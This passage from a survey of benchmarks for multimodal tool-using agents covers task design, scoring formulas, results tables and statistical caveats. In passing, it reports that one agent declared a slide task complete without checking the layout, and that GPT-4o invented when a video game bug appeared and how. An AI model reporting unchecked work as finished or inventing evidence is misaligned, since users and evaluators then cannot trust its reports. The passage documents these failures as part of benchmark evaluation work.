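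If the planner chooses captioning, one of its two tools is wrong according to the single reference plan, so its tool F1 is 50 and the whole plan counts as incorrect. The same plan is completely correct when the scoring also accepts the alternatives.

Accepting alternatives raised the share of correct plans by at most 4.65 points across all models and conditions. When the models generated whole plans and received parsing feedback, GPT-4's share rose from 70.63% to 72.44%, GPT-3.5's from 59.64% to 62.81% and Mixtral-8x7B's from 45.80% to 49.88%. The ranking of these three models did not change, and only about 6% of GPT-4's apparent errors were valid alternatives.

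This is reassuring but probably an underestimate, because the method replaces tools one position at a time and may miss plans with a different number of steps. In one task, a user wants a simple explanation and a picture for kindergarteners who ask why the sky is blue. The sampled plan searches Wikipedia, summarises the article and generates an image. A planner could reasonably skip the search and have the text generator write the explanation. That two-step plan might satisfy the user but would count as wrong.

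Input values are even harder to score against a single reference. When GPT-4's values also had to match exactly, its share of correct plans dropped to about 15%. A looser rule, which accepted any text that implied the reference text, raised the share to between 41% and 43%. Many of these values are prompts for a text or image generator, and there are many good ways to ask for a picture of a blue sky. Ma and colleagues therefore advise caution with scores for input values.

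### Short sequences and unseen pictures

No task in m&m's needs more than three tools, and 653 of the 882 need exactly three. Every plan is a simple sequence, so the benchmark can't test whether a planner can combine two branches or change its plan after an unexpected result. Even GPT-4 did worse on three-tool tasks than on two-tool ones, so the high scores may not carry over to longer plans.

The planners also received only text. As in TaskBench, the planner was given the name of an image file, such as "16611.jpg", but only the tools could open it. Ma and colleagues left planners that can process images for future work.

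*M³-Bench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested such planners on tasks with parallel branches, using 232 tools. People checked its reference runs too. The models still often gave tools the wrong inputs or departed from the structure of the reference run.

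## Human-written requests with working tools

Requests that GPT-4 writes to fit a plan, as in TaskBench, tend to reveal the plan. For *GTA* (General Tool Agents), Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) had people write the requests instead and told them to leave out the steps. The benchmark also has working tools and real photographs, screenshots and handwritten notes. It has 229 tasks with 252 images, and each task takes two to eight steps, with most taking no more than four.

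### The tools and the requests

| Category | Tools |
|---|---|
| Perception | Read text in an image, describe an image, describe part of an image, find a named object |
| Operation | Draw a box on an image, add text to an image, search Google |
| Logic | Calculate, solve equations, plot a chart, read a formula in an image, count objects |
| Creativity | Generate an image from text, change an image's style |

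Experts first wrote 15 sample tasks. For each one, annotators had to invent six new tasks that used the same tools in other situations, two that replaced a tool, and two that added or removed tools. For instance, a question about the price of the beers on a table led to one about boxes of eggs.

The annotators could not hint at a tool, which ruled out requests such as "please describe the image for me". Questions for the search tool had to require a search and have an answer that would not change, so they often name a year or a website.

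Three annotators with computer science backgrounds then solved each request by calling the tools. The reference plan is their record of every call, with its inputs and result. They had a plan by GPT-4 as a guide to the format, which may still have influenced some of the reference plans. They also discarded any request for which a tool misread the image. As in m&m's, this leaves few cases in which an agent has to cope with a faulty tool.

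Wang and colleagues' term for these requests, "real user queries", is slightly overstated, because researchers and students wrote them to fit an existing list of 14 tools. Still, many of the requests, such as working out how much of a bill went on food, are ones people might well ask.

### Planning a task about eggs

In the egg task, a user who wants to prepare 12 servings supplies a photograph of some eggs and a picture of a recipe, and asks, "How many boxes of eggs will I need in total?" If the photograph shows a box of 12 eggs and the recipe needs two eggs per serving, the user needs 24 eggs, or two boxes.

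| Step | Tool | Result | What the planner has to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Object counter | 12 eggs | The photograph shows how many eggs are in a box |
| 2 | Text reader | 2 eggs per serving | "This dish" is the one in the recipe |
| 3 | Calculator | 12 × 2 = 24 eggs | The recipe's quantity has to be multiplied by twelve |
| 4 | Calculator | 24 ÷ 12 = 2 boxes | The user wants boxes, not eggs |

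A request in the style of OpenAGI or TaskBench would ask the agent to count the eggs in the first image, read the recipe in the second, multiply by twelve and divide by the size of the box. The GTA request doesn't mention counting, reading or what either image shows, so the planner has to work out what information is missing and which image contains it.

Some of the reference plans are debatable. Wang and colleagues print the egg task twice, once with the calculator among the necessary tools and once without it. A planner that does the arithmetic itself would match one list but lose points on the other. In another sample task, the user wants to heat food for two minutes, but the button presses in the answer add up to 90 seconds, so the answer is right only if the start button adds another 30.

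### One step at a time or from start to finish

GTA tests each planner in two ways. In step-by-step mode, the planner is given the first few steps of the reference plan and writes the next one, without any tools running. For example, after the object counter has returned 12, the planner should call the text reader on the recipe. An early mistake doesn't affect later steps, so this mode shows which kinds of step a planner tends to get wrong. It also penalises harmless differences, since a planner that calls the text reader before the object counter gets the first step wrong.

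This mode has four scores:

- **InstAcc** is the share of steps without errors, and mainly reflects whether the planner follows the required format.
- **ToolAcc** is the accuracy of the choice of tool.
- **ArgAcc** is the accuracy of the tool's inputs. Wang and colleagues define it as the accuracy of the input names, but in their analysis they write that it concerns values and format.
- **SummAcc** measures the final answer when the planner has all the earlier steps.

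In end-to-end mode, the agent calls the tools itself and depends on its own earlier results. The main score, AnsAcc, covers the 172 tasks with text answers. For the 156 tasks with a single right answer, software checks the agent's answer against a list of required phrases and a list of forbidden ones. For a photograph of a basketball game, the required phrases might be "Lakers" and "Suns". The other 16 tasks, such as explaining a joke, each have three reference answers written by different people, and the score is the highest cosine similarity between the agent's answer and any of them. GTA also calculates a tool F1 for each of the four categories.

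### Scoring pictures without looking at them

The other 57 tasks end in an image, such as a map with the best-rated restaurant circled. Many different images could satisfy such a request, so GTA scores the inputs to the tools that make the image:

s = ∏ᵢ I(tᵢ ∈ T) × Sim(aᵢ, pᵢ)

tᵢ is an image-making tool in the reference plan, and T is the set of image-making tools the planner used. I equals 1 if tᵢ is in T and 0 otherwise. Sim is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the reference input aᵢ and the planner's input pᵢ. The symbol ∏ means the product of the results for all the tools.

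One task is to turn a photograph into a cartoon and put a title above the boy in it. If the planner's style instruction has a similarity of 0.9 and its text input has a similarity of 0.8, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the planner omits the title, the score is 0, regardless of the cartoon's quality.

The reasoning is that the inputs determine the image, so correct inputs should produce a correct image. But different inputs can be good, as in m&m's, and an input with a serious mistake can still be similar to the correct one. Another task, for example, asks for a picture of a boy in a T-shirt the same colour as a girl's top, which is pink. A prompt for a blue T-shirt would have only one wrong word and would probably score well.

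The formula counts only four tools, which draw boxes, add text, generate images and change their style. It omits the plotting tool, so it is unclear how GTA scores a task that ends in a chart.

### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested 16 language models from 2023 and 2024. All of them are now well behind the best models.

| Planner | InstAcc | ToolAcc | ArgAcc | SummAcc | AnsAcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
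| GPT-4 | 85.19 | 61.40 | 37.88 | 75.00 | 46.59 |
| GPT-4o | 86.42 | 70.38 | 35.19 | 72.77 | 41.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.63 | 42.91 | 20.83 | 60.24 | 23.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 64.75 | 54.40 | 17.59 | 73.81 | 23.44 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 48.83 | 24.96 | 7.90 | 68.70 | 13.32 |
| Llama-3-70B | 47.60 | 36.80 | 4.31 | 69.06 | 8.32 |

They concluded that the main bottleneck was giving tools the right inputs. ArgAcc was the lowest of the four step scores for every model and correlated most strongly with AnsAcc. GPT-4o was better than GPT-4 at following the format and choosing tools, but slightly worse at supplying inputs and worse at final answers.

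The comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is weak evidence because their AnsAcc scores differ by about nine tasks. ArgAcc also seems stricter than the tasks require. A typical task has about three tool calls. If each call needed inputs that ArgAcc would accept, a planner whose inputs were accepted 38% of the time would complete only about 5% of three-step tasks (0.38 × 0.38 × 0.38). GPT-4 answered 47% correctly, so either many of the rejected inputs would have worked or GPT-4 often recovered from its mistakes.

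"Wrong inputs" is also a misleading label for GPT-4's failures, because it made no tool call in 89% of the 62 input errors that were broken down. In 31 of them it wrote down its thoughts without calling a tool, and in 24 it asked the user for more information, although the request and images contained enough. Llama-3-8B made 260 errors, nearly all of them in formatting, and often wrote invalid JSON or tried to call several tools at once.

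Better formatting alone did little to improve answer accuracy. Extra training on correctly formatted tool calls raised a Llama-2 model's InstAcc from 31% to 72%, but its AnsAcc only from 4.0% to 6.5%.

With the image tasks included, GPT-4's overall score was 44.90%, which implies about 40% on the image tasks alone. The same calculation gives zero for seven of the 16 models. For Claude 3 Opus and Mistral-Large it gives a negative number, which is impossible, so some of their published scores are probably wrong.

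### Scores from 2026

*GTA-2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original tasks under the name GTA-Atomic and adds long, open-ended projects, on which the best model succeeded 14.39% of the time. It reports that leading models still score below 50% on the original tasks. These low scores are probably not due only to old models, since the project's code page, OpenCompass' *GTA*, lists GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 among the models added to its leaderboard in February 2026.

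Wizwand's *Multimodal tool-use on GTA*, a website's collection of results, has higher scores from March 2026.

| Planner | AnsAcc | ToolAcc | CodeExec |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.9 | 68.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.4 | 65.1 | 94.3 |
| GPT-4o | 57.1 | 63.4 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.2 | 56.8 | 74.2 |

GPT-4o scored 41.52 in 2024 and 57.1 here. Most of that gain probably comes from a different agent set-up, because the software that connects a model to its tools can greatly affect the score.

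The other two columns are even less comparable with the original scores. In *Multi-modal Agent Tuning* (2024), ToolAcc covers both the choice of tools and the summary of the answer, which GTA scores separately. *Iterative Tool Usage Exploration for Multimodal Agents via Step-wise Preference Tuning* (2025) and *Anticipatory Planning for Multimodal AI Agents* (2026) define it similarly, but *ReGRPO* (2026) defines it as the validity of tool calls. Because these definitions differ from one another and from the original, a ToolAcc of 68 in 2026 can't be compared with GPT-4o's 70.38 in 2024.

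CodeExec is the share of an agent's generated code that runs without errors. It resembles the pass rate in m&m's but has no direct equivalent in GTA, whose planners wrote structured tool calls instead of programs. *ReGRPO* sensibly lists GPT-4's original answer score of 46.59 and leaves its ToolAcc and CodeExec blank.

The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o is only 3.8 points, or six or seven tasks out of 172. This is surprisingly small, given that GPT-5 wrote nearly four times as many correct plans as GPT-4o in the test by Sun and colleagues. GTA may no longer separate strong planners well. Some of the remaining failures could come from the tools, from web pages that have changed since 2024 or from the lists of required phrases. Analyzing GPT-5's wrong answers would help settle this. Both sets of scores predate the leading models of late 2026.

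### Agent-X and the reasoning behind each step

*Agent-X* (Ashraf, Saqib and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark that people built by editing a model's drafts. Its 828 tasks cover six environments: general visual reasoning, web browsing, security and surveillance, driving, sports and mathematics. Some tasks have several images or a video, which GTA lacks. Like GTA, it has 14 tools, and tasks take three steps on average.

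A model that accepts images wrote three possible requests for each of 1,021 images or videos. Annotators picked and revised the best one, and rejected requests that were unclear or didn't need tools, which left 828 requests. The model then drafted a full solution to each, and people corrected its choice of tools, its reasoning and its answer.

This takes less work than writing everything by hand, but the requests can be less natural. One published example asks which store appears in a video and "what does the person dressing corresponds to in normal circumstances". The request doesn't name a tool, but a user seems unlikely to ask it.

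The main addition is a set of scores for each step, covering whether the step is correct, whether it follows logically from the others and whether the agent used its tools well. Suppose an agent miscounts the eggs as 10, misreads the recipe as needing one egg and still answers "two boxes", because 12 ÷ 10 rounds up to 2. The answer would get full credit under GTA's AnsAcc, but step-by-step grading would show both mistakes. The drawback, as with reference plans, is that the grader has to recognise any sound steps that differ from the reference solution.

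Ashraf and colleagues tested 10 models, and even the best completed fewer than half of the full chains correctly. These results, like GTA's original scores, are a limited guide to current models. Researchers still use both benchmarks to test agents after training, as in *MATRIX* (2025).

### Few tasks and a short list of tools

Paying people to write tasks is expensive, even though GTA's annotators earned only about $40 a day. GTA's main score is based on 172 tasks, about a hundredth of the number in TaskBench. With so few tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way, which is more than the gap between most neighbouring models at the top of the ranking. The tasks are also variations on 15 samples, so they are less varied than the same number of independently written tasks would be. All of them are in English.

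GTA's list of tools never changes and is short enough to fit in any prompt, so the benchmark can't test whether a planner would find the right tool among hundreds. Even so, a smaller selection of tools can help weak planners. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that it helped six of seven small models on GTA-Atomic. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) also criticizes GTA as stateless, meaning that the agent doesn't work in an environment that its actions change, such as a calendar or a shared folder.

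### Whether the tools are still necessary

Many of the models in the original test, such as Llama-3 and Qwen1.5, accepted only text, but a current model can look at the eggs and the recipe and answer "two boxes" directly. Six of the 14 tools extract information from images, and another two do calculations or solve equations. A strong model that accepts images can often do all of this itself. Five of the other six tools produce images, and AnsAcc excludes tasks whose final output is an image. For the tasks AnsAcc covers, web search is almost the only tool that such a model clearly needs, and the model may have learned some of the answers to those searches in training.

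This makes a high AnsAcc ambiguous, because the agent may have used the tools well or interpreted the images itself. GTA's tool F1 scores would reveal an agent that skipped the tools, but they would also penalise it for omitting unnecessary steps.

Running the same model with and without tools would separate the two abilities. On VisualToolBench, another benchmark for agents that work with images, Scale Labs found that GPT-5's performance fell by 11% to 14% without tools, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's improved by 2.7%. *OpenVisTool Bench* records this comparison for individual questions. On one question about a line in a chart, a Qwen 3.5 model averaged 0.8 with tools and 0.2 without, so that question is a much better test of tool use than one the model can answer from the image alone.

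## Open-ended work with live tools and files

Most GTA tasks end in a short answer that a program can compare with a stored one. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 are closer to office work. The agent gets a set of files and must produce a finished spreadsheet, slide or video clip, often using tools that run on outside servers. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a standard interface for agents to find and call such tools. Any agent that supports MCP can use a map service or spreadsheet editor that a developer has put on an MCP server.

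Open-ended tasks with live tools and files are harder both to do and to score. Edits to a file persist, so a mistake in a spreadsheet carries over into a chart the agent later draws from it. A live search can return different results from one week to the next. Many different slides could satisfy the same request, so each task needs a verifier, a program that checks whether the result meets the requirements, sometimes with a language model as judge.

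### The tools and tasks of TOBench

*TOBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 tasks, with 324 tools on 27 MCP servers. More than a third of the tools edit Word documents, presentations and spreadsheets. Another 31 control a web browser, 27 edit video and audio, 24 process images and four generate them. The collection also includes a speech recogniser, a speech synthesiser, and tools for searching the web and looking up maps, weather and share prices. For each task, the agent has up to 100 turns and gets only the relevant servers and some common utilities, so it doesn't have to search the whole collection.

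Sixty-seven tasks are customer service jobs for businesses such as hotels, shops and insurers. The other 33 involve creating something, such as an advertisement or a report on a bug in a video game. Besides the user's request, the agent receives a professional role and a few rules that the user doesn't mention. In one task, the user wants a furniture budget for a wedding and supplies a rough floor plan with one table marked as cancelled. The rules set the hotel's prices at $25 for a round table, $30 for a rectangular one and $5 for a chair. The agent has to count the furniture, excluding the cancelled table and its chairs, and build a spreadsheet with working formulas.

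A language model proposed the scenarios and drafted the requests. Two doctoral students then spent about a month collecting realistic cases and files, and the team discarded roughly two thirds of the cases, leaving about 200. The final benchmark has only 100 tasks because some tools were too unreliable to complete the rest. As in m&m's and GTA, this selection removes many cases in which tools fail.

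### Acting, looking at the result and revising

Liu and colleagues designed the tasks around a cycle in which the agent uses a tool, looks at the result, and revises its work if something is wrong. They built a server that turns slides, documents and spreadsheets into images so that the agent can inspect the layout as a person would.

One of their failed runs shows what happens when an agent skips that step. A hotel manager wants a welcome slide for Leo, a boy who is turning ten and loves space. The agent has to turn a photograph of Leo into a picture of an astronaut, place it on a slide that follows the hotel's template, and add a title, a greeting and the hotel's logo. The run went like this:

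1. The agent opened the photograph and the logo, but read the template only as a list of layouts, without looking at it.
2. It generated the astronaut picture, opened it and correctly judged that it met the request.
3. It added the title, greeting, picture and logo to the slide at positions it chose itself.
4. It saved the file, extracted the slide's text, listed the objects on the slide and confirmed that the file existed.
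5. It declared the task complete.

The finished slide had overlapping elements and formatting errors, and the agent had enough information to suspect this. When it extracted the text, the tool returned "Welcome Title", the template's placeholder, which was still on the slide alongside the new title. The agent had also set the top of the logo at 7.5, apparently in inches. That is the full height of a standard widescreen slide, so the logo may have been below the visible area. An image of the slide would have shown both problems, and the task rules required the agent to check the layout after finishing.

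Inspection alone doesn't guarantee a good result. In another task, Qwen3.5-Plus had to place two signatures on the correct lines of a lease. It kept adjusting their size and position from turn 5 to turn 40 but could not judge positions accurately enough, so the landlord's signature still covered printed text and the tenant's ended up over the footer.

Liu and colleagues sort the agents' mistakes into four groups:

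- **Tool choice:** the agent picks an unsuitable or nonexistent tool, or omits a necessary step such as saving the file.
- **Tool inputs:** it gives a tool the wrong worksheet, a page number beyond the end of the document or an option that doesn't exist.
- **Perception:** it misreads an image, a recording or the connection between them.
- **Checking:** it doesn't inspect the result, or checks only something like the file's name and size.

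A fifth group covers failures that are not the agent's fault, such as a server breakdown. Mistakes in choosing tools and supplying inputs were the most widespread. Stronger models made fewer of these mistakes, and their remaining failures were mostly in perception and final checks.

Several perception failures occurred because the model viewed too little of a video. While investigating a complaint about a delivery courier, MiniMax-M2.5 viewed roughly one frame every ten seconds. It missed the courier throwing the food and concluded there was no evidence of aggression. GPT-4o viewed only the first frame of a game recording, then invented the time a bug appeared and the steps that caused it.

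### Every check has to pass

Software drafted a list of checks for each task, and people reviewed it. Some checks are simple enough for ordinary code, such as whether a file has the right name or a spreadsheet has the right columns. Others need a model that can look at the result, for instance to judge whether a slide follows its template. A third kind examines the record of tool calls or repeats a live query to confirm that a fact came from a search and not from the agent's memory.

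A task counts as a success only if every check passes. If eᵢⱼ is 1 when task i passes check j and 0 when it fails, the score for a task with mᵢ checks is:

Sᵢ = eᵢ₁ × eᵢ₂ × … × eᵢₘᵢ

Suppose six checks cover the welcome slide's file name, title text, greeting text, font sizes, logo and layout. If only the layout is wrong, the score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, the same as if the agent had produced no file.

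The wedding budget task shows how strict the grading is. Gemini 3 Pro got the tables right but counted 28 chairs instead of 27, so its total was $220 instead of $215, and the task counted as a failure.

Requiring an agent to pass every check makes sense for work that someone intends to use, because a single error, such as a wrong total in a budget, can make the result unusable. But an agent can have a low success rate even when it does most of the work correctly. If it met each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would succeed on 53% of tasks with six checks and 35% of tasks with ten.

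### The scores and their margin of error

People succeeded on 94% of the tasks. The best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, managed 41%.

| Planner | All tasks | Easy service | Hard service | Easy creation | Hard creation | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 41.0% | 65.5% | 0% | 70.0% | 15.4% | $0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.0% | 44.8% | 20.0% | 70.0% | 0% | $2.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.0% | 48.3% | 10.0% | 60.0% | 0% | $2.62 |
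| Qwen3.6-Plus | 32.0% | 55.2% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 15.4% | $0.52 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.0% | 58.6% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 7.7% | $0.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.0% | 48.3% | 10.0% | 60.0% | 7.7% | $3.03 |
| GPT-5 | 26.8% | 35.7% | 11.1% | 70.0% | 7.7% | $0.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.0% | 27.6% | 0% | 60.0% | 0% | $0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 6.1% | 7.1% | 0% | 20.0% | 0% | $0.34 |

The gap between people and models is far too large to be an accident. The order of the models is much less certain, because 100 tasks are a small sample of all the tasks that the benchmark could have included. The standard error of a success rate p over n tasks is:

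√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.41 × 0.59 / 100) ≈ 0.049

The score of 41% has a standard error of about 4.9 points, and Claude Opus 4.6's score of 32% has one of 4.7 points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(4.9² + 4.7²) ≈ 6.8 points, and the 9-point lead would be only 1.3 times that. Two equally good models would differ by 9 points or more about 18% of the time.

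Both models attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would be more precise. If they disagreed on 25 tasks, for example, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, and the lead would still be less than twice that. Qwen3.5-Plus also had the highest score of the 18 models in the results table, and the top score in a large group tends to be partly due to luck. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore weak evidence that it is the better agent. Two thirds of the lead comes from easy customer service tasks, of which Qwen3.5-Plus solved 19 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 13.

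The test included two successive versions of each of three models, and the newer version scored lower in all three cases. Qwen3.6-Plus was 9 points below Qwen3.5-Plus, GPT-5.2 was about 5 points below GPT-5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 2 points below Gemini 3 Pro. It seems unlikely that all three developers made their models worse at this kind of work. Chance probably explains part of the pattern, and the agent set-up may have suited the older versions better.

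The scores for smaller groups of tasks are even less reliable. There are only 13 hard creation tasks, so each is worth 7.69 points, and the best score of 15.38% represents two successes. The true success rate for that score could be from about 2% to 45%. The results show that these tasks were very difficult for all the models, but not which model handled them best.

Developers have released stronger models since then, so the table probably understates what agents can do at the end of 2026. In May 2026, the leaderboard on the project's website, Pi3AI's *TOBench*, still listed only models from the original paper.

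### Matching an agent's calls to a reference run

For M³-Bench, Zhou and colleagues compared the agent's tool calls with a reference run. The 211 reference runs contain 1,337 calls, or about six each. An exact comparison would be too strict, because one agent might search a shop for "Pepsi 20 oz bottle" and another for "20 oz Pepsi". The matching therefore works by similarity:

1. Software writes each call as a line of text with the tool's name and inputs.
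2. A language model turns each line into an embedding, and software computes the cosine similarity of each pair of calls.
3. Software compares only calls to the same tool, and rules out any pair with a similarity below 0.6.
4. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning items in pairs, finds the one-to-one matching with the lowest total cost, where the cost of a pair is 1 minus its similarity.

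The last step matters when an agent calls the same tool several times. Suppose the reference run has two product searches and so does the agent's run, with these similarities:

| Reference call | Agent searches for "Pepsi" | Agent searches for "soda, 20 oz bottle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Pepsi 20 oz bottle" | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| "Sprite 20 oz bottle" | 0.55 | 0.80 |

A program that took the closest pair first would match the reference search for Pepsi with the search for soda, at 0.88. The remaining pair, at 0.55, would be below the limit, so one call would have no match. The Hungarian algorithm instead chooses pairs at 0.85 and 0.80, so both calls have a match.

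Zhou and colleagues asked 30 researchers to sort 40 pairs of calls into strong, medium and weak matches, and used their answers to choose the limit of 0.6 and a stricter one of 0.8 for confident matches. One weak match paired a search for the drug spironolactone with a search for "urinary system drugs".

Matches can occur at any step, so an agent that later corrects a bad call still gets credit for the correction. Other measures cover the structure of the run, such as whether the agent reversed two steps or spread calls over several steps when it could have made them together.

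GPT-5 had the best overall score, 0.482 on a scale of 0 to 1. It made 63% of the reference calls, but only 26% of its own calls matched a reference call. The reference run had six calls on average, while GPT-5 made about 15, of which four matched. Some of the other 11 were probably failed attempts. Others may have been sensible steps that the reference run does not include, as with the extra tools in EmbodiedToolBench.

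The matching can also misjudge calls. A useful search on a different website gets no credit, because only calls to the same tool can match. A call with one wrong digit in a date or map coordinate may count as a match even if the error would ruin the result, because its input can be very similar to the correct one.

### Conversations, several images and a changing state

*MM-ToolSandBox* tests agents on 258 tasks, each with three to six images and two to five exchanges with a simulated user, played by GPT-5.4. The agent works in 16 simulated phone apps, including a shop, and its actions change the data in them. In one task, it reads numbers from product photographs, works out how many items to buy and puts them in a shopping cart. The user then changes the plan, and the agent has to correct the cart.

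There are 511 tools, too many to describe in one prompt, so the agent searches for them by keyword. Finding the right tools was not the main difficulty for strong models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus used almost the same share of the expected tools, but Opus succeeded on 48.8% of tasks and Sonnet on 33.7%. Merging the tools into as few as 30 larger ones also did not consistently change success rates.

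Opus scored highest, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 48.1%. In 70 of its 132 failures (53%), Opus followed the right procedure but took wrong information from an image, most often by misidentifying an object. About half the failures of the smallest model tested, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, were in planning or carrying out the procedure. As models get better at choosing and ordering tools, a larger share of their failures comes from misreading images.

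Scores were nearly 20 points lower when the user sent all the images at the start than when they arrived one by one. When the images came at the start, the agent often had to return to one after dozens of tool calls. Surprisingly, tasks in which the user changed the goal had the highest success rate. Their requirements cover only what has to happen after the change, so the agent could ignore or forget the earlier conversation without losing points.

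An agent can work by writing Python code or by making structured tool calls. The better choice here depended on the model, whereas in m&m's in 2024, structured calls in JSON had the advantage. Code raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate by 7.7 points and a large Qwen model's by 6.6, and made almost no difference to GPT-5.4. Kimi 2.6 did better with structured calls. The structured version also includes a tool for running code, so the comparison does not fully separate the two methods.

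### Audio and video files in a terminal

In *MMTB*, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave agents 105 jobs with media files, all but seven involving audio or video. They based the jobs on real sources, mainly advertisements for freelance work, and replaced the clients' files with recordings they could legally publish. The jobs include removing a constant hum, choosing an actor's best take and merging three videos with a separate soundtrack. The agent works in a terminal (a text window for typing commands) and has ten minutes per job.

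Heo and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with different kinds of access to the files. When the agent had no direct access to sound or video, it had to convert recordings first, for example by transcribing speech or extracting text from single frames.

| What the model could take in directly | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text | 12.4% |
| Text and images | 10.5% |
| Text and audio | 25.7% |
| Text and video | 28.6% |
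| Text, images, audio and video | 37.1% |

Full access tripled the number of successes, from 13 to 39. Converting everything to text, as HuggingGPT did in 2023, can therefore greatly reduce the number of tasks agents solve. Conversion also raised the average cost by a factor of 1.6 to 7.7 on tasks that agents solved both with full access and by converting files they couldn't open directly.

But tools still mattered. Codex CLI, OpenAI's terminal agent, ran GPT-5.2 without direct access to audio or video and solved 17 tasks (16.2%). Gemini 3.1 Pro failed six of these even with full access. The six included removing the hum, correcting a delay between sound and picture, and transcribing a photographed page, all of which a suitable program can do precisely. The two systems used different models, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference.

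They also tended to fail for different reasons. In 47% of its failures, the agent with full access had the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. Codex CLI ran out of time while setting up or running tools in 39% of its failures. Its average run took 529 of the 600 seconds allowed, so a longer limit might have helped it considerably.

The scores are low partly because Heo and colleagues screened out tasks that simple agents solved easily. There is also no human score for comparison. Professionals normally do this work in graphical editing programs, so a terminal would put them at an unfair disadvantage.

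### What each verifier can miss

| Benchmark | What the verifier examines | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| TOBench | Finished files and the record of tool calls | Code and a model judge; every check must pass |
| M³-Bench | Tool calls and the final reply | Similarity to a reference run, plus four model judges |
| MM-ToolSandBox | The whole conversation and the data in the apps | A model judge with five criteria; code separately compares the data |
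| MMTB | Finished files only | A program for each task, with a pass mark |

Code-based checks give the same result every time and work well for exact requirements, such as the number of chairs in a budget. They are much worse at detecting when a slide looks wrong. A program could confirm that Leo's greeting is in 24-point type and still miss a picture on top of it.

A model judge can look at the slide, but its verdicts need checking too. Zhou and colleagues warn that a judge may favour models trained in a similar way, give credit for a long and confident explanation, or fill gaps in the evidence from its own knowledge. Such favouritism could affect TOBench, because the judge is always Gemini 3 Pro, which is also one of the models under test, according to the project's code page, Pi3AI's *TOBench*. In MM-ToolSandBox, the ranking of agents hardly changed when two judges from other companies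 scored the same runs, and there was no sign that the original judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had favoured Claude models.

That judge was too strict, however. Three people labelled 100 runs and, by majority vote, passed 44 of them. The judge passed only 34, two of which the people had failed. It therefore recognised 32 of the 44 good runs (73%) and wrongly passed 2 of the 56 bad ones (4%). If these error rates apply to Claude 4.5 Opus, its true success rate p satisfies:

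0.727 × p + 0.036 × (1 − p) = 0.488

This gives p ≈ 0.65. The correction is rough because it depends on only 100 runs, but it suggests the best agent may have completed well over half of the tasks rather than slightly under half.

The pass mark can also hide how much of a task a failing agent completed. MMTB records partial scores between 0 and 1 as well as passes and failures. On a task that asked for a transcript with the speakers identified, the agent with full access scored 0.58 and Codex CLI scored 0. Both failed, but the partial scores show that the first had done much of the work. TOBench's multiplication rule removes this information.

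### Realism against repeatability and diagnosis

The requests and files in these benchmarks are far closer to real work than OpenAGI's damaged photographs with German labels. Unlike a planner that only writes a list of tools, an agent here has to find out what the files contain, cope with rules the user never mentions and decide when its work is good enough.

Live tools make the results harder to reproduce. TOBench needs accounts with Google and an image-generation service, and either company can change its product. Some of its checks repeat a search or a weather query, so they have to run soon after the agent finishes, before the correct answer changes. Pi3AI provides a script for rerunning tasks that failed or ended abnormally. Rerunning a task is reasonable after a server breakdown, but rerunning ordinary failures would give an agent a second chance and raise its score.

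Comparing tool calls instead of results only partly solves this problem. In one M³-Bench task, the agent must find the most volatile of several cryptocurrencies and then look up its price. If a different currency is the most volatile on the day of the test, the correct second call may no longer match the reference run.

MM-ToolSandBox avoids changes of this kind by simulating all its apps. When its designers repeated whole runs on the same 258 tasks, the success rate varied by less than 1.3 points, but using a different set of similar tasks would add a standard error of about 3 points to the best score. MMTB also keeps its files and checking programs fixed, but Heo and colleagues ran each agent only once per task. Their time limit includes waiting for the model's server, so a slow connection could turn a success into a failure.

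It is also harder to find out why an agent failed. A TOBench run can take dozens of turns but is scored only 0 or 1, so someone has to read the record of the run to find the cause. Even then, the cause may be unclear. For example, an agent that misplaces a signature might have misjudged the position or misunderstood the tool's coordinates.

The finding that Opus failed mainly by misreading images has a similar weakness, as its authors acknowledge. It comes from the judge's separate verdicts on procedure and accuracy, not from an experiment that changed one thing at a time. Running the same tasks with the images' contents written out as text would be a better test. If Opus then succeeded on most of the 70 tasks where the judge had blamed a misread image, the finding would be much more convincing.

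## Training the planner and changing its tools

A ranking of models seldom shows why one agent does better than another, because models differ in size, training data and much else. Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. In such experiments, researchers have retested a planner after extra training, restricted the plans it can write, and changed the tools it can call.

### Learning from the score of a finished plan

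Ge and colleagues trained three open models on OpenAGI using Reinforcement Learning from Task Feedback (RLTF). The planner writes a plan for a training task, software runs the plan on the task's samples, and the output score becomes the reward. Training makes the planner more likely to write plans that earn high rewards.

Ordinary training can't use this score directly. It calculates how a tiny change in each of the model's parameters (its internal numbers) would change the score, and that calculation can't pass through a list of tool names and a series of separate expert models. RLTF therefore uses REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that needs only the reward and the probability that the planner gave to its own plan:

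gradient ≈ (1/N) × Σ (R − b) × ∇ log P(plan)

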